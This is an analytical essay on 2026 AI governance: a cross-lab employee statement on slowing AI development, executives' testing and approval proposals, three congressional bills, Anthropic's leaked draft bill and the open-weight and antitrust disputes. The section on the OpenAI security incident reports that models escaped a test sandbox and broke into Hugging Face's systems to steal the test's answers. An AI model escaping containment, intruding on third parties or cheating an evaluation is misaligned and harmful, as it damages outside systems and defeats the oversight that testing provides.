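Meta declined to comment. But on the day the statement appeared, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an op-ed in the *Wall Street Journal* arguing that the defining question was who would have access to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people (Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026)). In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he said he was surprised that many AI developers' discourse was "so filled with doom", and he criticized the idea that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power". The signers had not asked for concentrated power, so he was not exactly rejecting their request. Still, his message was very different from his chief scientist's, who warned in a comment on the statement that society might not be ready for the rate of AI progress.

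### The security incident at OpenAI

On July 21, a week before the statement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability. They reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the test's answers. The models included the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had weakened their tendency to refuse dangerous requests to measure what they could do. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and began containing it before OpenAI's staff contacted the company.

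Semafor reported that Altman called the incident "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally" and said OpenAI had stopped training the model involved. One signer, Meta data engineer Walker Smith, described the incident as an undeniable warning that the industry was not ready for such systems.

The incident cannot have created the agreement by itself. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on June 4, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and Hassabis published his plan a week before OpenAI's disclosure. Most signers who left comments wrote about competition or the speed of progress, not about Hugging Face. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote, for example, that models were doing more of the work every month. The incident probably persuaded more people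 to sign and made it easier for OpenAI to endorse a request that many of its researchers already supported.

### Why a company might want everyone to slow down

The competition the signers describe is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each act in their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose that companies A and B are competing for $100 billion in future profits. If they develop AI at the same speed, they split the money equally. If only one slows down, the other gets $80 billion. A serious accident would wipe out both companies' profits, and its probability is 40% if neither slows down, 30% if one does and 10% if both do.

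If both race, for example, each company has a 60% chance of earning $50 billion, so its expected profit is $30 billion. The table shows expected profits, in billions of dollars, for every combination.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A: 45, B: 45 | A: 14, B: 56 |
| A races | A: 56, B: 14 | A: 30, B: 30 |

A earns more by racing whatever B does: $56 billion instead of $45 billion if B slows down, and $30 billion instead of $14 billion if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and expect $30 billion each, although they would expect $45 billion each if both slowed down.

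A promise to slow down would not solve the problem, because either company could gain $11 billion by secretly breaking it. A government could solve it with a $20 billion fine on any company that raced. Racing would then be worth $36 billion if the other company slowed down and $10 billion if it also raced, so each company would do better by slowing down, whatever the other did. The fine would work only if the government could tell who was racing, which is why the signers asked for technical tools as well as rules.

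An employee who thinks A is moving too fast could recommend that A slow down while B races, which costs A $16 billion, or that the government slow both companies, which earns A $15 billion. Only the first recommendation goes against A's commercial interest. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to slow the whole industry, so signing it did not require anyone to put safety ahead of their employer's profits.

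This conclusion depends on how much racing raises the risk of an accident. If the risk were 10% whatever the companies did, each would expect $45 billion from racing together. Slowing down together would gain them nothing, and would lose them money if the delay had any cost. An official therefore needs evidence beyond the signatures to judge whether the staff are right about the risk.

A developer that is behind may prefer to keep racing, since a slowdown could preserve the leader's advantage. A foreign developer outside the agreement could also overtake those who kept to it, and Axios reports that US companies and policymakers fear losing the lead to China this way.

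A slowdown that helps both companies does not necessarily help the public. Fewer accidents would benefit everyone, but customers might wait longer for better products and pay more for them. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the statement, acknowledged this difficulty. A group of chatbot subscribers later sued several developers over their leaders' calls for a slowdown.

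### What signers added in their comments

Seventy of the first-day signers left public comments, and some wanted much more than the statement asked for. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". David Clyde, also of OpenAI, feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Micah Carroll, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for misaligned models, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development".

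A ban would threaten OpenAI's business even if it applied to every company, so Carroll was willing to consider a policy that conflicted with the companies' shared commercial interests as well as OpenAI's own. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic asked for binding regulation "now", because she considered the risks too serious to leave to voluntary commitments. Swante Scholz of Google criticized his employer directly, writing, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe much more likely.

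Wolfe made the more practical request that US developers be more open about how they train frontier models and use them internally, so that the public and policymakers could make informed decisions about the pace of progress. Companies could start this without waiting for an international agreement, although each would give up some secrecy.

Other signers had reservations about the statement. Joshua Achiam, who had criticized OpenAI's subpoenas the year before, hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". Danny Sawyer of Google thought trying to pace AI development could do more harm than good, but preferred a carefully planned attempt to a sudden one during a crisis. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" because he opposed regulatory capture and distrusted governments with such powerful technology. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller developer,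 warned that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands.

More than a thousand people signed the statement, but an official could not infer from this that they supported any particular rule. Carroll and Sawyer endorsed the same sentence but would probably disagree about a bill that slowed development next year. Only about 6% of the signers commented, and they may have had stronger opinions than the rest.

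### Why did OpenAI and Anthropic endorse it?

Anthropic probably agreed with the statement, since it had asked for a similar mechanism almost two months earlier and its chief executive signed in his own name. But the endorsement required little of Anthropic, and a leading developer could benefit from a joint slowdown, so the endorsement is not evidence that Anthropic would accept a loss.

OpenAI's endorsement resembles Altman's 2023 request for licensing, when the company supported a rule for future models that had no immediate cost. OpenAI did not say how fast would be too fast or promise anything about its own development. It had already pledged in its safety policy to pause development if a model reached the "critical" level of risk. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face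 incident might have crossed that threshold, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

OpenAI did make some sacrifices. It shut down the research prototype and tightened its internal controls "at the cost of research velocity", and in early August it slowed the release of its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). These steps are better evidence of real concern than the endorsement, because OpenAI took them without a guarantee that competitors would do the same. Shutting down the prototype was a small sacrifice, however, because OpenAI had never planned to release it.

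Both companies also had a commercial reason to want an orderly system. Nolan reports that the Trump administration had recently forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, and that Anthropic had lost several weeks when it had to suspend two models. A developer that already faces unpredictable delays may prefer international rules it can plan for, especially if they bind its rivals.

The companies could have shown more commitment by starting on the tools themselves, as John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, suggested in his comment. In a September 4 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws also called on all frontier developers to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing development. Antitrust law gave the companies a reason to hesitate, but they could have published draft methods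 for verifying a slowdown without agreeing to slow down.

Staff may have influenced OpenAI's decision to endorse the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The company also had reason to keep those researchers happy after the dispute over Leading the Future that spring. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organize the statement, The Decoder reports. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode less than a year earlier, so its endorsement suggests some change of attitude.

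But management could also have influenced staff. Soares was sure that the companies' communications teams had fought over the wording, though he offered no evidence. If he was right, OpenAI may have endorsed the statement because the text had already become harmless to the company. Pachocki and Chen are OpenAI leaders, so their signatures don't show that junior researchers persuaded their bosses.

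OpenAI most likely endorsed the statement because its leaders were worried, its researchers wanted the statement, and endorsing it would do the company too little harm to justify a dispute. Meta's chief scientist and director of alignment signed, but the company did not endorse the statement. Their signatures are more informative than most of the others because they had no company position to follow and their chief executive was publicly complaining about doom on the same day.

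## The 2026 proposals for mandatory testing and approval of frontier models

The employees who signed the July 2026 statement did not say which rules they wanted. By mid-July, their chief executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a plan for outside testing of frontier models. By December, members of Congress had put forward three bills that would let the government block a dangerous model, a power that the laws in California, New York and Illinois do not give to any agency.

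### What the three executives proposed

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the first proposal in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed regulating frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside testers would check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorized and inspected.

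Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, AI companies would fund a similar body and the federal government would oversee it. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, but passing the review could later become a condition of selling them.

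Sam Altman of OpenAI, writing in the Financial Times, preferred a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. An international forum led by the United States would certify countries and companies, and those that did not comply could lose access to frontier models and to markets. In June, OpenAI had also published a blueprint for US policy that would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the duties in the blueprint were steps in a sequence rather than a list, and that OpenAI had not spelled out which steps had to come first. If a duty depends on something the government has not yet built, it places no burden on developers until the government builds it.

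Amodei's plan would have exposed the companies to the most risk, because an agency could have blocked releases from the start. Hassabis's plan would have burdened them little until the reviews became mandatory, and a regulator funded by the industry may find it hard to be strict. One feature of Altman's plan fits the moat theory. If the penalty is losing access to frontier models, the companies that own those models would presumably help enforce the rules against everyone else.

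The Trump administration had already held up models from both Anthropic and OpenAI that summer, so none of the three was choosing between regulation and no regulation.

### Who would be covered

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) gave the most detail about which developers the rules would cover. A developer would have to meet two conditions. Its models must take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 53. It must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

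The spending test closes a gap in SB 53, which puts a startup that has billions from investors but almost no sales in the group with lighter duties. Under Anthropic's framework, that startup would face every duty once it spent $1 billion a year on research. A startup that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, earned $80 million and spent $300 million would have no duties under the framework.

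Covered developers would have to hire at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. Anthropic suggested paying evaluators from government money or a common industry fund so that they wouldn't depend on the companies they judge. It also suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign those with good ratings at random when the stakes were high.

### Amodei's plan for slowing down

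In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that testing was no longer enough: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He asked companies to host outside evaluators and give them nearly the same access as employees, and he wanted governments and industry to control the pace of development together. He also wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic promised to host evaluators whether or not its rivals did.

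Amodei (2026) set out the legislative plan in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He listed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the plan, the government could block risky training as well as risky releases. A developer that had trained a much stronger model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause, partly because he feared that authoritarian states would get ahead.

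The wait would set some developers back much more than others. Suppose a new model lets a company's researchers work twice as fast. In 75 days they would have done 150 days' work at the old speed, so a 75-day wait sets the company back 75 days. If a rival's new model speeds up its research by only a fifth, the same wait sets the rival back 15 days. If the rival's model is not much stronger than its last one, the rival may not have to wait at all.

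So this rule would let trailing developers catch up with the leader. A rule that held every developer to the same rate of improvement would keep the leader ahead. Either rule would be consistent with Amodei's five principles.

Anthropic was arguably the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that it was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf saw these as reasons not to let Amodei, or the industry, decide the pace. They also suggest that a delay would be expensive for Anthropic. But Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to the September essay, and companies that are behind have less to lose from slowing the leader.

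### Three bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. According to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill took its core from a 269-page draft on AI policy that had circulated for seven weeks, and it sorts developers into three tiers by size, with roughly five companies at the top. The July version covered anyone who had trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk has the same thresholds as California's (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

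Congress moved slowly on AI. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Trahan later revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support. Around the start of December, Senator Adam Schiff introduced a stronger proposal, the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of another, the SAFE AI Act. Maloy was the only Republican backing any of the three.

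Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of FRONTIER would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
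| How the government could stop a model | It could block a dangerous one, but there are no binding federal safety standards | No release without approval | Models must meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release |
| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes |

The SAFE draft would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, or the resources the company puts into developing them. CAISI could also require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. Under this rule, Hugging Face would probably have had a strong claim against OpenAI after the July break-in. Hashim and colleagues think the draft's main weakness is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

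### Where the companies stand on the bills

The MONITOR and SAFE proposals were only days old on December 4, and no large developer seems to have taken a public position on either. The executives' own plans give some idea of what each company could accept.

Amodei's November plan is closest to SAFE, since both include embedded evaluators and limits on self-improvement. Anthropic's framework only partly matches SAFE on liability. It would not let developers use compliance with federal rules as a defense against lawsuits, but it would not create new grounds for suing. Under SAFE, Google would have to accept much more than Hassabis proposed, because his reviews would be voluntary at first.

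If the moat theory is right, MONITOR should appeal to OpenAI, because it is the closest proposal yet to the licensing that Altman requested in 2023. If OpenAI opposes it, the company will find it hard to say that it was only waiting for a federal bill. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's audit law in May, but Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, later accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat audit requirements in other states, including Massachusetts. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports the accusation and OpenAI's response that it was working on safeguards governments had not yet required.

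While the FRONTIER Act was before Congress, Anthropic was circulating a bill of its own, which turned out to be weaker.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on October 16. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department could have stopped a model only by convincing a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could have suspended a model.

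The court would have decided without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and it would have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the nonprofit that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. He said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

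Four months earlier, Amodei had asked for something like the FAA, which can ground an airplane without first winning a lawsuit. The agency in Anthropic's own draft would have to win one before it could act, which would make it much weaker. Anthropic's June framework had included lawsuits as one possible safeguard against an overbearing regulator, but it had also offered lawmakers the option of an agency that could act directly, and it suggested temporary orders for emergencies. For its draft, the company chose the option that restrained the government most.

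The October draft was also less strict about evaluators than Anthropic had suggested in June. Anthropic had warned that developers might choose the most lenient evaluator, and had suggested standards and perhaps licenses for evaluators. The draft let evaluators certify themselves and let developers pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

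The two documents conflict most directly over state laws. Under the framework, Congress would override those laws only if federal rules matched the strongest measures Anthropic had proposed. The draft would have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting without meeting that condition.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns, but said its draft bill had better provisions than FRONTIER's on security, models that escape containment and automated research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thought Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone.

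Anthropic had reason for that fear, since the administration had forced it to suspend two models. This could explain why it wanted a court involved, but it does not explain the self-certified evaluators, which would have made audits cheaper for every developer and protected none of them from political pressure. The draft also resembles Anthropic's 2024 request that California not enforce SB 1047 before any harm had occurred, except when a catastrophe was imminent. The October draft may be a better guide to the company's position on this question than Amodei's June essay.

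Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Amodei's much stronger plan followed in November. Anthropic may have intended to publish it all along, but the criticism also gave the company a commercial reason to do so, because it attracts researchers and customers partly through its reputation for caution.

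### What the staff said

Everyone Hashim quotes against the draft worked outside Anthropic. Staff at the frontier developers spoke publicly about the danger of racing but said much less about bills.

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

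Hubinger is clearly safety staff, and he wrote this while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Few investors want to hear that a company has no plan for controlling its future products, so his warning went against Anthropic's commercial interest. However, Amodei's own warnings had made it safer to say such things there than at most companies.

At OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, told Axios that "the big issue" was the lack of a formal policy, at OpenAI and elsewhere, for publicly reporting serious incidents. Ball's criticism was milder than Coxon's, but legislators could use it more easily.

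The Office of Rep. Whitesides presented the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct answer to the July employee statement. The bill would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors without human help. This monitoring would cost developers little, so support for it from the statement's signers would not show whether they also wanted the approvals in MONITOR or the liability in SAFE.

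### The strongest case that approval rules are a moat

As with the 2023 licensing plans, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could pay for certification and wait for approval far more easily than a startup could. The argument that the rules would favor these companies is stronger when it includes open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If the law requires developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, a powerful open-weight model may fail to get approval however well its developer tested it, even if the law doesn't mention open weights.

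Closed developers would gain if a testing rule took future open models off the market. Suppose a business can run an open model for $20,000 a month or pay $60,000 for a slightly better closed one. The open model limits what the closed developer can charge. Without future open models, the developer could raise its price, and the businesses paying it would include startups too small for the rule to cover.

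Costs therefore fall on different companies depending on what the rule requires.

| Requirement | Who bears the heaviest cost |
|---|---|
| The same certification process for every developer | Small developers, as a share of revenue |
| Approval before release | Startups with nothing else to sell |
| Duties above a revenue or spending threshold | Large developers |
| A wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | The leading developer |
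| The ability to withdraw a released model | Open-weight developers and the businesses that rely on them |

According to Lawfare, startups dispute that a $500 million revenue threshold spares them higher compliance costs. They could be right if, for example, large customers began to demand the same documents from every supplier.

### The dispute over open-weight models

On July 24, Microsoft organized an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, to discourage the government from limiting open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies and organizations among the signers, including NVIDIA, Amazon and the startup investor Y Combinator. They argued that closed models can also fail or be misused, in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also argued that open weights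 let many researchers look for weaknesses and develop safeguards.

The signers also defended distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. They called it a widely used and legitimate technique that policymakers should not confuse with theft.

Most of the best-known signers had a commercial interest in open models. NVIDIA sells chips to whoever runs them, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers. OpenAI, which signed later, is a surprising signer because it makes most of its money from closed models. A company that wanted safety rules to remove cheap open competitors would have had no reason to sign.

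Anthropic did not sign. It published a reply three days later, saying it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". According to Willison, Amodei repeated in the reply his concerns about cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments with better AI than America's, and called for a crackdown on distillation "on an industrial scale".

Anthropic denies that it ever sought a ban on open-weight models, and none of its published proposals would ban them as such. But its June framework would let an agency, in extreme cases, require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use. An open-weight developer could not comply, so the framework might stop the most powerful open releases. In August Amodei said he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" and also address their particular risks, but he did not explain how to do both.

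The crackdown on distillation would more plainly serve Anthropic's commercial interest. A rival that trains on Claude's answers gets part of the benefit of Anthropic's research without paying for it. Distillation also raises a safety concern, since the rival's model may lack Claude's safeguards, but Anthropic would want to stop it even if every copied model were safe.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

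In August the investor Gavin Baker criticized Amodei on a podcast co-hosted by David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, and Sacks repeated his accusation that Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture. Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic had tried "very hard" to make proposals that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power but attributed this to the cost of computing.

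Sacks responded to Amodei's post by arguing that an AI agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China. He wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies thought it too powerful to centralize. Kahn, who reported the exchange, argued that regulated industries can still be competitive, and noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Restaurants are a poor comparison because opening one costs far less than training a frontier model. Kahn's other example, the car industry, is better. It is heavily regulated and concentrated, but he thinks regulation is not the main reason for the concentration.

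Sacks made a more precise objection in October, after the leak. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the draft's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He is right that computing gets cheaper and that more startups will cross any fixed threshold, so his criticism would be fair if a bill had only that test. The remedy is to add a second test based on revenue or spending, like the one in Anthropic's June framework.

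His theory is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft, which lets evaluators certify themselves and makes dangerous models difficult to block. A company that wanted rules so strict that only it could comply would not want either provision. The draft looks more like the other kind of capture, in which a company weakens the rules it has to follow.

Sacks also opposed almost any binding rule, so his accusation is less useful for telling good proposals from bad ones. In September he said it was up to developers to make their technology safe and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. When Amodei published his November plan, Sacks called it regulatory capture as well, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Yet the waiting period in that plan would probably hurt Anthropic more than any startup.

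### The antitrust suit

On September 18, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

Such an agreement could hurt customers, but the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies made one, and several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of that. American courts also generally let competitors lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

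Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety, but Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) had already asked the developers for a joint pacing framework. A private agreement of that kind would carry much more legal risk than the executives' essays. Legislation would avoid most of that risk, because a company that slows down to obey the law does not need an agreement with its rivals. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to ask for rules instead of acting together, but also an excuse to wait.

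### The accusation that Anthropic is racing

On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose political arm had sponsored SB 1047, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Within a week the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

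Sacks thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger to get rules that help it, while the Center for AI Safety thinks the danger is real and that Anthropic is adding to it. Both doubt that Anthropic's calls for regulation excuse its conduct, but only Sacks's criticism is a reason to reject the rules, since officials should want stricter ones if the Center is right.

In his November essay, Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy. He argues that a leading developer can push its rivals toward safer practices because they compete with it for researchers and customers. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and that Anthropic has made many mistakes. But he maintains that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and he cites the embedded evaluators it has accepted without a law requiring it to.

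The evaluators are a real concession, though Anthropic's rivals may soon have to make a similar one. By early December the White House had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. The 60-to-90-day wait is the concession that would answer the Center most directly. Anthropic could adopt it alone, but might lose its lead to a company that did not.

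## What a survey and studies of policymaking add to the cases

Employees who sign a statement, donate to a candidate or resign in public have chosen to speak, so their views may not be typical of safety staff. A survey can reduce this problem by asking people inside and outside the companies the same questions. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues ran such a survey in April and May 2023, just before Altman asked the Senate for licensing, and reported the results in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023).

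### A survey of experts inside and outside the companies

The researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 92 experts and received 51 responses. Twenty-five respondents worked at "AGI labs", a category that included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Thirteen worked at universities and 13 at nonprofits and think tanks. The researchers chose people for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, so the lab respondents resemble safety staff more closely than the signers of most open letters do.

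Respondents rated 50 statements about what labs should do, on a scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). Labs already followed some of these practices, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, while others, such as registering large training runs with a government, would have been new.

Lab staff gave the practices an average rating of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for universities. Schuett and colleagues reported both gaps as statistically significant (p < 0.001), but found no significant difference between the groups on any single practice. The gap between labs and civil society is small, equivalent to a respondent moving nine of the 50 answers up by one step.

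So in 2023 these lab experts were no more reluctant about safety practices than experts elsewhere, and may have been keener. Of all respondents, 98% agreed that labs should commission outside audits of powerful models before releasing them. At most one person did not agree, so at least 24 of the 25 lab staff supported these audits. The yearly audits in SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed in 2024, were closer to another survey item, outside audits of how a lab governs itself. Respondents as a whole gave that item a lower score of 1.3.

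### Where lab staff differed from outsiders

The averages for particular practices are more mixed.

| What labs should do | Lab staff | Universities | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let researchers from other labs examine a model before release | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Tell other labs before releasing a model | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
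| Warn people whom a model will harm before releasing it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Tell the government before releasing a model | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Lab staff were more in favor than outsiders of letting other researchers examine their models, but less in favor of telling the government about a release. They were also less supportive of pausing development after finding sufficiently dangerous abilities, rating this practice 1.4, while everyone else rated it 1.9. Of these practices, telling the government and pausing are closest to the powers in the later approval bills, so staff might prefer scrutiny by fellow researchers to control by officials.

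The differences are small, so they are weak evidence for that interpretation. Among 50 practices, some gaps of this size will appear by chance. Lab staff may also have had good reasons for their answers, such as doubting that any agency was ready to use the information, but the researchers did not ask for reasons.

The test behind the overall result also has problems. It pooled everyone's ratings and counted how often a rating from one group was higher than a rating from the other. Twenty-five people rating 50 practices give at most 1,250 ratings, and 13 people give at most 650, so there are at most 812,500 pairs to compare. The published statistic for labs and civil society is 1,106,715, which exceeds that maximum, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong.

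A more basic problem is that pooling treats 50 answers from one person as 50 separate pieces of evidence. Someone who strongly agrees with everything adds 50 high ratings to their group. The comparison is between 25 people and 13, so the reported p-value makes the difference look much more certain than it is.

The lab group may not represent all the labs either. Of the 12 lab employees who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI. Two of the survey's authors and at least seven of its named respondents also helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 proposal that discussed licensing, so the survey and the proposal partly reflect the same people's opinions. The researchers acknowledged that they had probably favored experts they already knew.

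The survey's main limitation is the wording of its statements. The statement on audits did not specify who would choose the auditor, what the auditor could see or what would happen if a model failed. The statements also covered what labs should do, not what the law should require, so a respondent could have given every practice the top rating and still opposed SB 1047. Similarly, Anthropic had a detailed safety policy in 2024 but asked California not to prescribe the contents of such policies.

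### How companies influence officials

Wei and colleagues studied how companies try to influence policy, and some of these methods depend on having respected experts on staff. They held 17 interviews, each 40 to 60 minutes long, with experts they chose from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Two other members of the team then sorted the answers independently.

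Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Influence over academic research came up in ten, and companies' control of information about their models in nine. The status of industry experts and executives came up in seven, as did influence over the media. These counts don't measure how well each method worked, and the table may have prompted some answers. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US AI policy.

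Safety staff can help set the agenda without saying anything untrue. When a company publishes a careful policy for testing its models, officials may start from that policy and argue about its details, which the company's staff know best. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Officials may never discuss whether the government should be able to stop a release.

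Companies also choose which experts officials meet. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies can back academics who already sincerely hold views that suit the companies, instead of paying anyone to change their mind. A developer could do the same with its own researchers. If one prefers voluntary standards and another wants licensing, it could send only the one who prefers voluntary standards to Washington. That researcher's advice would be sincere, but officials would not hear the case for licensing from the other researcher.

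### What businesses cite in public comments

US agencies usually invite written comments before they make a rule. Critics have worried that companies might use these comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material. To test this, Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract the sources cited in the 2,664 comments they studied, after checking its output against comments they had labeled by hand. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

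A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table shows how often other commenters cited sources relative to businesses.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
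| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 | 1.2 |

These differences are statistically significant, except those in trade associations' use of research and in government bodies' and universities' use of law.

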